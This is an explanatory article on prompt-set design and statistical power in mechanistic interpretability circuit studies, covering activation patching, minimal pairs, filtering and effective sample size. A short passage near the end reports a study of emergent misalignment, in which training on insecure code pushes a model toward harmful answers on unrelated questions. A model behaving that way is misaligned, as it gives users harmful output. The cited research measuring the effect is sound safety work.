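# Small hand-curated prompt sets in mechanistic interpretability: semantic purity against statistical power

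## What is a circuit study, and what part do its prompts play?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its output. Much of this work on language models consists of circuit studies, in which researchers choose one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the model responsible for it. They run the model on a set of prompts, interfere with its internal activity and measure how the output changes. Researchers usually curate the prompts manually. They write, select or check them by hand, or they write templates, which are sentence frames with slots that a program fills with names, places or objects.

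### Inside the model

The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream, and treats it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the stream at one position and writing to it at another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, also read from and write to the stream, but they work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's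 logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

Each component adds its output to the stream, so a later component can use the output of any earlier one. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour.

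The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

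### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution and observing how the output changes. The crudest method replaces the component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, possibly because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant.

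The replacement can also be an activation copied from a run on a single other prompt, which is called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the procedure as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. For example, the clean prompt could be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The two prompts are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under study. The logits below are invented for illustration.

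| Run | Input | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John gives the drink | 16.0 | 12.0 | +4.0 |
| Corrupted | Mary gives the drink | 12.5 | 15.5 | −3.0 |
| Patched | Mary gives the drink, with one head's activation taken from the clean run | 13.5 | 14.4 | −0.9 |

During the clean run, the researcher saves the output of every head. The corrupted run gives the baseline logit difference, −3.0. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with its saved clean value and lets all later layers recompute. The logit difference rises to −0.9, so this head's patching effect on this pair is 2.1 logits. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, 7.0, gives a score of 0.30, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every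 other head.

The difference between the two names' logits is a better measure here than the logit of "Mary" alone. Many components raise the logits of both names, for instance by promoting names in general where one should come next, and subtraction cancels this shared effect. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 in favour of the right name across 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated.

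Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, placing a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not equivalent. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation was necessary. If two heads can each do the same job, corrupting either one alone changes little, although restoring either one helps. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads take over copying the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

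Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. The result is the circuit's faithfulness, commonly computed as

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where each term is an average logit difference and the baseline is the model with every component ablated. With the invented numbers above, a circuit that reached +3.0 by itself would score (3 + 3) / (4 + 3), or about 0.86.

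A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from the model's activations, such as whether the repeated name in a sentence is the first or the second one mentioned. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends probing only as a source of hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. Probes also depend on curated prompts, because someone has to label each input with the property.

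### What the prompts decide

In a circuit study, unlike in most experiments, the data help define the question as well as answer it. *Indirect object identification* sounds like a general grammatical skill, but Wang and colleagues measured performance on sentences from 15 templates, with names that are single tokens and a subject who always gives something to the other person. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced an algorithm for finding circuits, describes a common workflow that starts with researchers choosing a metric and a data set to pin down a behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that a task in this literature has no formal specification beyond these choices.

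They ran a standard discovery algorithm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an even mix of prompts from two unrelated tasks, simple addition ("10 + 50 =") and remembering which object is in which box. It returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found from one task alone failed on the other, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on the boxes and the box circuit scoring 0.12 on addition. Almost all (98%) of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. The algorithm averages each edge's score over all the prompts and keeps the top edges, so it will return one circuit whether or not the prompts share a mechanism, and high faithfulness is no evidence that they do.

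The prompt set also supplies the counterfactual, the altered input that researchers compare with the original. Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" patched against "Joe Biden is the leader of". This comparison picks out components that distinguish Merkel from Biden and misses any that register only that the answer is a country. In the worked example above, both sentences repeat a name, so a head that signals only that *some* name occurs twice would behave alike in both runs and score near zero. To catch it, the researcher would have to corrupt the sentence by having a third person, say Alice, hand over the drink, so that no name repeats. Wang and colleagues took their reference averages from sentences with three different names because averages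 over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. The effect can be large. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts to GPT-2 XL either by swapping the subject for a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum") or by adding random noise to the subject's vectors. The peak that seems to locate factual recall in the model's MLP blocks was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

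More recently, *CircuitSteer* (2026) described a method that selects components by contrasting two groups of prompts. One test on Gemma-2-2B kept the target prompts the same, changed only the contrast prompts, and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either). On a toxicity task, replacing the original contrast prompts with general web text lowered the index to 0.07. The steering vectors computed from these circuits (directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour) still pointed broadly the same way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, and had a similar effect on the output. Circuits with few edges in common can evidently be used to steer a model in much the same way, which is reassuring for steering but a reason for caution about treating any one circuit as an explanation.

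Researchers therefore have reason to control tightly what changes between prompts. *Semantic purity* here means the degree to which the prompts in a set vary only in the concept or behaviour under study. The term is not standard; researchers more often write of controlled prompts, minimal pairs or a narrow distribution. The John and Mary pair has high purity because one word changes while the grammar, setting and length stay the same. If the corrupted prompt were a sentence about the weather, a patch would carry over differences in topic, syntax and length along with the names, and researchers could not tell which difference had changed the output. Purity is relative to a concept, so a set that is pure for the identity of the repeated name may be useless for studying whether the model detects repetition.

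### From one pair to a population

One pair of prompts yields one patching effect, and researchers want a statement about the behaviour in general. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make the step explicit. Write S(e, x, x′) for the patching effect of component e on a clean prompt x and its corrupted partner x′. The component's population score is the expected effect over the distribution D from which the pairs come:

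μ(e) = E[ S(e, x, x′) ], with (x, x′) drawn from D.

Nobody can run every possible pair, so a study estimates the score by the mean over its n pairs:

μ̂(e) = (1/n) · Σ S(e, xᵢ, x′ᵢ), for i = 1 to n.

Méloux and colleagues define S for patching a corrupted activation into the clean run, so helpful components get a negative score. The worked example instead restores a clean activation, so helpful components score positive there. Both versions use the same averaging, and in both, D covers the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones. Changing how the sentences are corrupted therefore changes the quantity the study estimates, even if every clean prompt stays the same.

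The estimate has a sampling error. Suppose that five pairs give patching effects of 2.1, 1.1, 2.9, 1.6 and 2.3 logits (invented numbers again). Their mean is 2.0, but another five pairs would give a different mean. The standard error, about 0.3 here, is the typical size of that variation between samples. Researchers can also estimate it with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis many times on samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Four times as many independent pairs would halve the standard error. However, prompts from one template share most of their words, so the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information, may be well below the actual number of prompts.

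Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. With a standard error of 0.3 logits, a head whose true average effect is 2 logits will almost always be detected, but one with a true average of 0.2 will usually be indistinguishable from a head that does nothing. High purity can give a small set more power, because the effects may vary less from pair to pair when fewer irrelevant features vary.

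The standard error only describes how far the estimate may lie from μ(e) for the distribution D that the researcher chose. Often the claim of interest concerns a broader population, for example all English sentences in which someone gives something to someone else. Call the component's average effect there μ*(e). The total error then splits into two parts:

μ̂(e) − μ*(e) = [ μ̂(e) − μ(e) ] + [ μ(e) − μ*(e) ].

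The difference between the estimate and μ(e) is sampling error, which shrinks as the researcher adds prompts of the same kind. The difference between μ(e) and μ*(e) comes from narrow coverage and does not depend on n. A researcher who fills the frame "When … and … went to the store, … gave a drink to" with ten thousand pairs of names will estimate the average effect for that frame very precisely, but will learn nothing about the effect for "Mary was thirsty, so John bought a drink for".

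Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, make nearly the same distinction for whole circuits. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same distribution, and rephrasing variance is the change when they reword the prompts. A better scoring method reduced resampling variance in their experiments. They trace rephrasing variance to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different templates. Narrow coverage does not always cause an error, since a component may have the same average effect in both populations, but researchers can establish that only by testing prompts from outside the original set.

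## Why do researchers write small, tightly controlled prompt sets?

Natural text is hard to use for activation patching because two sentences from the web seldom have the same number of tokens or differ in only one respect, and usually several next words would be acceptable. Researchers avoid these problems by writing the prompts themselves. Indirect object identification relies on such a prompt set. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this task the most widely used in circuit discovery.

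### The indirect-object set and two successors

One of the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues wrote reads "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A", where capitals mark the slots. The model reads everything up to the last slot and must predict the name that fills it. A program filled the name slots from a list of 100 English first names, and the place and object slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word on these lists is a single token. All 15 templates introduce the two people with "and" and stop just after "to". In 13 of them, one person gives, or means to give, the other something. The other two end with "said to", so the set is slightly broader than the paper describes.

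Each template comes in two name orders. In the BABA order, John and Mary go to the store and John gives Mary a drink. The ABBA order swaps the first two names, so Mary and John go to the store and John gives Mary a drink. If all the sentences were BABA, a model could succeed by always naming the second person mentioned, and mixing the orders removes that shortcut.

Fifteen templates in two orders each make 30 sentence frames, and 100 names make 9,900 ordered pairs, so the program can produce 297,000 sentences without changing a place or an object. Wang and colleagues drew 100,000 of them to measure the model's behaviour, but averaged their patching results over samples of a few hundred pairs. The larger sample keeps the sampling error low but still contains only 30 frames. A "small" prompt set may thus mean few prompts, as in the patching runs, or many prompts from few templates.

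Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used a single template in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should favour two-digit endings above 32. The researchers filled the template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as wars and pilgrimages, and 768 start years. To make the corrupted version of each prompt, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally raises the probability of endings above 32 then raises the probability of every ending above 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt.

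Each prompt in the docstring set, as Zhang and Nanda describe it, contains a Python function and the start of its docstring, a description that lists the function's arguments in order. The model has to supply the next argument's name. All the names are random English words, and a transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks gives the correct name 56% of the time. The designers added extra arguments to the function's definition so that the model could not find the answer by counting lines.

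| Set | Templates | What fills the slots | Prompts used for patching | Corrupted partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 15, in two name orders | Names, places, objects | More than 200 pairs | Three unrelated names |
| Greater-than | 1 | Nouns and start years | 490 | Start year ends in 01 |
| Docstring | 1 | Random words | 200, in Zhang and Nanda's test | Random word in place of the right argument |

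### Tokens that line up and answers of one token

When researchers patch a single position, they copy what the model computed at, say, the tenth token of one prompt into the tenth position of another. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the tenth token is the second "John". If the partner prompt replaces "Mary" with a name that takes two tokens, its tenth token is the comma. The patch then overwrites information about a name with information about punctuation, and the output may change for a reason unrelated to the experiment. Mean ablation has the same problem. A given position may hold a subject in one template and a verb in another, so Wang and colleagues averaged only over sentences from the same template.

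Restricting the lists to one-token words keeps the positions aligned but reduces coverage. Tokenisers tend to reserve single tokens for frequent strings, so the rule biases the lists towards common names and objects. The greater-than set has the opposite bias. Its task requires years that split into a century and a two-digit ending, but GPT-2's tokeniser keeps frequent years such as 1700 whole, so Hanna and colleagues dropped all single-token years, including the multiples of 100. They also dropped the highest and lowest remaining year of each century so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending.

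Researchers can score a prompt with a single-token answer by making one comparison of logits at one position. With longer answers, they would have to follow several predictions in a row or judge free text. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. They ended each prompt with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be a bare letter. Otherwise the model could have spread its probability over near-identical tokens, such as the same letter with and without a space before it.

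But comparing two logits is a lenient test. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had the same model continue 300 indirect-object prompts and counted a success only when the first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of them. The two figures measure different abilities, though the scoring may not explain the whole gap, because the templates and word lists also differ from Wang and colleagues'.

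### Changing one variable at a time

A minimal pair lets researchers choose which difference to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find components that deal with the landmark, and with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find those that store the language. Zeroing an activation removes any information it carried about the landmark or the language.

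Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to a harder question. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name could do so by passing on either the name to avoid (John) or the position where it first appeared (say, as the first of the two names). In ordinary sentences the two signals always agree, so the researchers wrote partner sentences that kept or reversed each signal separately, with a third version in which the name was random. They then patched the heads' outputs from these partners into the original sentences and measured the logit difference in favour of the right answer.

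| Signal about the name's identity | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six values fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t,

where p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an intact, random or reversed identity signal. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. It is hard to see how anyone could have separated the two with sentences from ordinary text, where names and positions do not vary independently.

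Even a one-word change can alter more than the researcher intends. In early work on the docstring task, researchers replaced "param" with "arg", assuming the two were equivalent. The result confused them until they noticed that the model treats "param" specially.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow variations for exploring what each component tracks. They advise confirming a proposed circuit on a wide distribution of prompts in which every variable in the hypothesis changes. A prompt set built for exploration may therefore be too narrow to confirm a circuit.

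### Replacing words or adding noise

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts with symmetric token replacement rather than random noise. In this method, researchers swap the key words for similar ones of the same token length. The corrupted prompt is then also a valid example of the task, with its own right answer, and either prompt in a pair can serve as the clean one. Random noise is easier to use because it works on any text and doesn't require a partner sentence.

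Zhang and Nanda's main evidence comes from the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. Over 500 clean indirect-object prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under symmetric replacement, the heads behaved the same way with the two names' roles swapped. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the heads that steer this attention, the logit difference returned to 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise, where 1 means full recovery. Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, although they call this evidence tentative.

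On the greater-than task, replacement identified several of the heads that earlier studies had found, while noise identified a mostly different set. Noise sometimes exaggerates effects, but when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp. Since neither method gives consistently larger effects, the main reason to prefer replacement is that it keeps the model's internal state close to what ordinary inputs produce.

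Keeping the model in that state makes the prompts harder to collect. Each factual prompt needs a partner with the same number of tokens and a different answer. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs from two existing collections. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that researchers had rarely used noise in recent work. They also objected that with slightly weaker noise the model can often still recover the right answer.

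Researchers also use alternatives to replacement. When Chen and colleagues test a circuit, they set every edge outside it to zero by default. Activations patched in from a similar prompt still carry much of the original information, and a circuit that depends on that information may fail when it runs alone. Replacement shows where the model processes the difference between two prompts, but a harsher ablation may be a better test of whether a circuit can perform the task unaided.

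### Ability, inspection and cost

Researchers also choose prompts that the model can answer correctly. They calculate patching scores by dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and if the model fails on the clean prompt, that gap may be close to zero or have the wrong sign. Lieberum and colleagues needed their largest model for this reason. On four-option questions, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about chance, while the 70-billion version reached 68%. The researchers then kept six topics on which it did particularly well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to identify. Hanna and colleagues instead started with GPT-2 small, because its size suits detailed study, and then had to devise a mathematical task simple enough for it.

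Small sets also let a person read every case, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi give as a reason for their 300 prompts. A reader may notice a badly formed sentence or a word with two meanings that an average could hide.

The computation required also used to be a strong reason to keep prompt sets small. Exact patching needs at least one model run for each component on each prompt. One sweep over GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks takes 76,440 runs with 490 prompts, and 1.56 million with 10,000. Hanna and colleagues measured behaviour on 10,000 prompts but patched with 490, "for computational reasons". Testing edges takes far more runs. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, judging by the counts Chen and colleagues report, so testing each one on 490 prompts would take about 16 million runs.

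Researchers have found ways to reduce this computation. Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct contribution to the output from ordinary runs over 128 prompts, then patched only the 45 components that contributed most. Newer methods use gradients to estimate the importance of all the edges together, so the computation no longer grows in proportion to the number of edges. Limited computation is therefore a weaker reason to use a small set than it was in 2023, but researchers still need aligned prompts and clean contrasts.

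### How a recent study curated its prompts

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that determines whether a sentence should continue with a living agent or an inanimate cause. A person, such as an engineer, is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a storm is more likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". An existing collection of minimal pairs was unsuitable because the sentences in each pair differed only in the final noun, which is the word the model has to predict. With that noun removed, the two prompts were identical and there was nothing to patch.

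They built their own set around the template "The [patient] was [verb] by the", and curated it in several steps.

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed words in ten subject areas, such as vehicles and cooking. Each area had 20 nouns, 10 verbs that suggest a human agent and 10 that suggest an inanimate cause. The researchers checked the lists by hand. All combinations within each area gave 20,000 pairs.
2. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each unfinished sentence made sense. The researchers kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" exceeded 0.90 for both members, which left 16,305 pairs.
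3. They read a sample of 200 pairs and found all of them meaningful.
4. They removed pairs whose noun or verbs took more than one token in any of the four models under study, which left 9,532.
5. For each model, they kept the pairs on which it showed the intended preference. This left between 4,300 and 4,734.
6. They drew 500 of these to find the circuit and used the rest to evaluate it.

The original 20,000 pairs use one template and at most 200 nouns and 200 verbs. A hand check of 200 random pairs supports the automatic scoring. It found no bad pairs, so it is unlikely that more than about 1.5% are bad. But the automatic scoring tested only whether a sentence made sense, which is easier to satisfy than the requirement that it suggest the right kind of noun. One pair contrasts "The program was reviewed by the" with "The program was encrypted by the", and the set treats the second as calling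 for an inanimate cause. All four models barely distinguished the two sentences, but people also encrypt programs, so it would be harsh to call that a mistake.

The fifth step removed about half of the remaining pairs. Punzo and colleagues compared the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people with that of a similar number of inanimate nouns. A pair passed if the nouns for people had the higher average in the first sentence and the lower average in the second. The pass rate was 45% to 50%, compared with 25% expected by chance. However, a pair also fails if the verb shifts the model's preference in the right direction without reversing it. The discarded half therefore probably includes both real failures and pairs on which the model was sensitive to the verb but favoured one kind of noun in both sentences.

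### What disappears with the wrong answers

Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model gets right. Zhang and Nanda, for example, drew 200 arithmetic problems and discarded those that GPT-J got wrong. This filter is appropriate for studying how a model produces correct answers, but it becomes a problem when researchers describe the result as the way the model handles the task in general.

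Let q be the share of prompts that the model gets right. A component's average patching effect over all prompts is then

E[S] = q · E[S | right] + (1 − q) · E[S | wrong].

A filtered study estimates only E[S | right]. Suppose a head has an average effect of 2.0 logits on the prompts the model gets right and none on the others (invented numbers). GPT-2 small's success rate on the animacy pairs is 49.5%, so the head's average effect over the whole set is 0.99 logits, about half of what the filtered study would report. On the original indirect-object sentences, where q is 0.993 by the logit comparison, the same filter would hardly matter. Adding more prompts does not fix this coverage error, because the filter always removes the ones the model gets wrong.

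Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not explain the models' failures or estimate how common the mechanism is across the full set. The filter also leaves each model with different pairs, which complicates comparisons, so they ran an additional search on pairs common to all the models.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails. They built 300 indirect-object prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects, and the model failed on 61. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the 255 with other objects (7.5%). The pattern held when they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, with failure rates of 75% to 93.3% on the keys prompts. The choice of object clearly affected performance in this test, although researchers usually treat the objects as interchangeable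 filler.

The reason for the failures is less clear. Any first word other than the right name counted as a failure, so the model may often have continued with a word like "the" rather than the wrong name. The researchers also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, most of which are inactive at any time. One feature, which an automatic label associates with cryptographic keys, was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. When the researchers removed it, the number of right answers on the keys prompts fell from three to two. This suggests that the feature correlated with the failures but did not cause them, at least on its own.

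If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had kept only the prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly, 239 would have remained, including just three of the 45 keys prompts. The model would have scored perfectly on the filtered set, and nothing in it would have shown that the choice of object mattered.

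## How much evidence does a small prompt set contain?

Twenty prompts may be enough to show that an attention head matters, but far too few to show that it matters more than another head. Researchers can use a power calculation to estimate how many prompts they need, but they first have to guess the size of the effect and how much it varies across prompts.

### Detecting one component

Suppose a component has a true average patching effect of d, and its effects on individual prompts have a standard deviation of s. With n independent prompts, the standard error of the mean is s/√n. At the usual 5% level, researchers accept that an effect exists if the observed mean lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of samples, the observed mean will be higher than d minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power when this point sits exactly on the threshold:

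d − 0.84 · s/√n = 1.96 · s/√n.

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/d)² ≈ 7.85 · (s/d)².

A researcher needs about 8 prompts if the standard deviation s equals the mean effect d, and about 31 if s is twice d. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation was often near half the mean for exact edge effects and often above the mean for a fast approximation, so s = d is a reasonable middle case.

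The formula is unreliable for very small samples because its normal approximation treats s as known. The five invented patching effects used earlier had a mean of 2.0 logits and a standard deviation of 0.69. For those values the formula gives less than one prompt, but nobody can estimate a standard deviation from a single prompt. A t-test accounts for the uncertainty in s and requires about 10 prompts rather than 8 when s equals d. Even the t-test assumes that the effects are roughly bell-shaped, and one extreme prompt can distort a sample of ten. The approximation works better for weak effects because they require larger samples. With the same standard deviation of 0.69, a component with a true average of 0.2 logits would need about 92 pairs.

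In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the same formula for comparing two language models on a test. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. That figure uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models' scores, but Miller's stated assumptions imply 1/12, which would reduce the number to about 727.

When the number of prompts is fixed, researchers can rearrange the formula to find the smallest effect they could reliably detect, 2.80 · s/√n. With 490 prompts, as in the greater-than study, this is 0.13 standard deviations. This calculation is particularly useful when a study finds no effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits work better on words about as common as those used to find them. They found no reliable advantage, but reported that their test had 80% power only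 for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so smaller advantages could exist.

Researchers can use the same calculation to decide how many parts of a network to study. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) aimed to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in how often people completed an interpretability test correctly. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the power analysis gave a minimum of 86 units per model. The study used 84, which divided evenly among the participants.

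### Testing thousands of edges

A researcher who tests 10,000 edges at the 5% level should expect about 500 false positives if none of the edges has an effect. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but each edge must then pass a much stricter threshold. The table shows how many prompts each test then needs for 80% power, using the normal approximation.

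| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Prompts if s = d | Prompts if s = 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8 | 31 |
| 156 (heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small) | 0.0003 | 20 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 29 | 117 |
| 32,500 (about all edges in GPT-2 small) | 0.0000015 | 32 | 128 |

The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of edges tested, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. Testing 10,000 edges instead of one requires less than four times as many prompts. The approximation again gives too low a number, and a t-test would need about 40 prompts rather than 29. Even so, a few dozen independent prompts are enough to pick out strong edges from the whole model.

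Two other corrections can detect more effects from the same data. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never detects fewer effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted edges. If 500 of the 10,000 edges had a real effect with s = d, Benjamini–Hochberg would need about 15 prompts, compared with 29 for Bonferroni. It is better suited to a long list of candidate edges, where a few mistakes do little harm, than to a claim about one particular head. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every pairwise comparison, including those a user might have left out of the report.

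Researchers can also reduce the number of tests by choosing components on one set of prompts and testing them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) measured 144 heads on a copying task, chose the five with the largest effects and tested them on held-out prompts. The five heads' average effect exceeded that of each of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of control heads, for a p-value of 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 draws can give. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would have required a value below 0.00035, but testing the chosen heads on fresh prompts made that correction unnecessary.

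### Ranking components

Comparing two components takes far more prompts than detecting either one. Suppose two edges have average effects that differ by 10%, each has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and their scores vary independently. The difference between the scores on one prompt then has a variance of about 2s², while its mean is only 0.1 · s. The required number of prompts is

n = 7.85 · 2s² / (0.1 · s)² = 1,570.

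If the standard deviations were half the mean, the researcher would still need about 393 prompts. Only a large gap can be detected with few prompts. If one average were half the other, about 39 prompts would be enough under the first assumption.

This matters for algorithms that keep only the edges with the highest average scores. Edges just above and just below the cut-off may have almost the same true effect, so a small prompt set gives little reason to keep one and drop the other, though it gives much stronger reason to keep the strongest edges.

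An overall ranking can still be stable. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the rankings of all 144 heads on the two prompt sets had a correlation of 0.974. This correlation mostly reflects the wide gaps between strong and weak heads, and it would remain high even if many closely ranked heads swapped places.

### How purity can raise power

The 1,570 prompts in the example depend on the assumption that the two scores vary independently. If researchers measure both on the same prompts, whatever makes a prompt unusual may affect both scores in the same way and cancel out when they subtract one from the other. For two measurements with the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r,

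variance of the difference = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

| Correlation r | Prompts needed to detect a 10% difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 785 |
| 0.9 | 157 |
| 0.99 | 16 |

A correlation above 0.5 makes the difference less variable than either measurement alone. A negative correlation makes it more variable, and might occur when two heads perform the same function on different prompts.

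Minimal pairs exploit this cancellation. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how far the first step of training on insecure code would push a model towards harmful answers to unrelated questions, and compared this with the first step of training on the same code presented as teaching material. Over 75 clusters of prompts, the push was larger without the teaching framing, by about 7% of the shared baseline. The difference is small, but the two measurements had a correlation of 0.99 across clusters, and the 95% confidence interval comfortably excluded zero. That interval implies that a paired study would need about 30 clusters to detect a difference of this size, while an unpaired one would need roughly 3,000 per condition.

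Using the same sentence frame for every prompt can also raise power by lowering s, but the result then applies to a narrower population. Pairing does not require narrowing the population, since each pair can use a different frame as long as its two members match. A study with 200 minimal pairs in 200 different frames could have high purity within pairs and broad coverage, although writing the pairs would take much more work than filling in a template.

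### What templates do to the count

All the calculations so far assume independent prompts. If a head has an unusually large effect on one sentence from a template, it may well have a large effect on other sentences from that template too. Suppose a set has k templates, with m prompts from each. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the share of the variance in effects that comes from differences between templates. The variance of the overall mean is then

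ρs²/k + (1 − ρ)s²/(km).

Extra fillings reduce only the second term. Setting this variance equal to s²/n_eff gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Templates | Fillings of each | Total prompts | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 27 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 30 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30 |
| 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 273 |

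If results from fillings of the same template have a correlation ρ of 0.5, then 1,500 prompts built from 15 templates with 100 fillings each provide about as much evidence as 30 independent prompts. Using ten times as many fillings would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, where k is the number of templates. Spreading the same 1,500 prompts over 150 templates would make the effective sample size about nine times as large.

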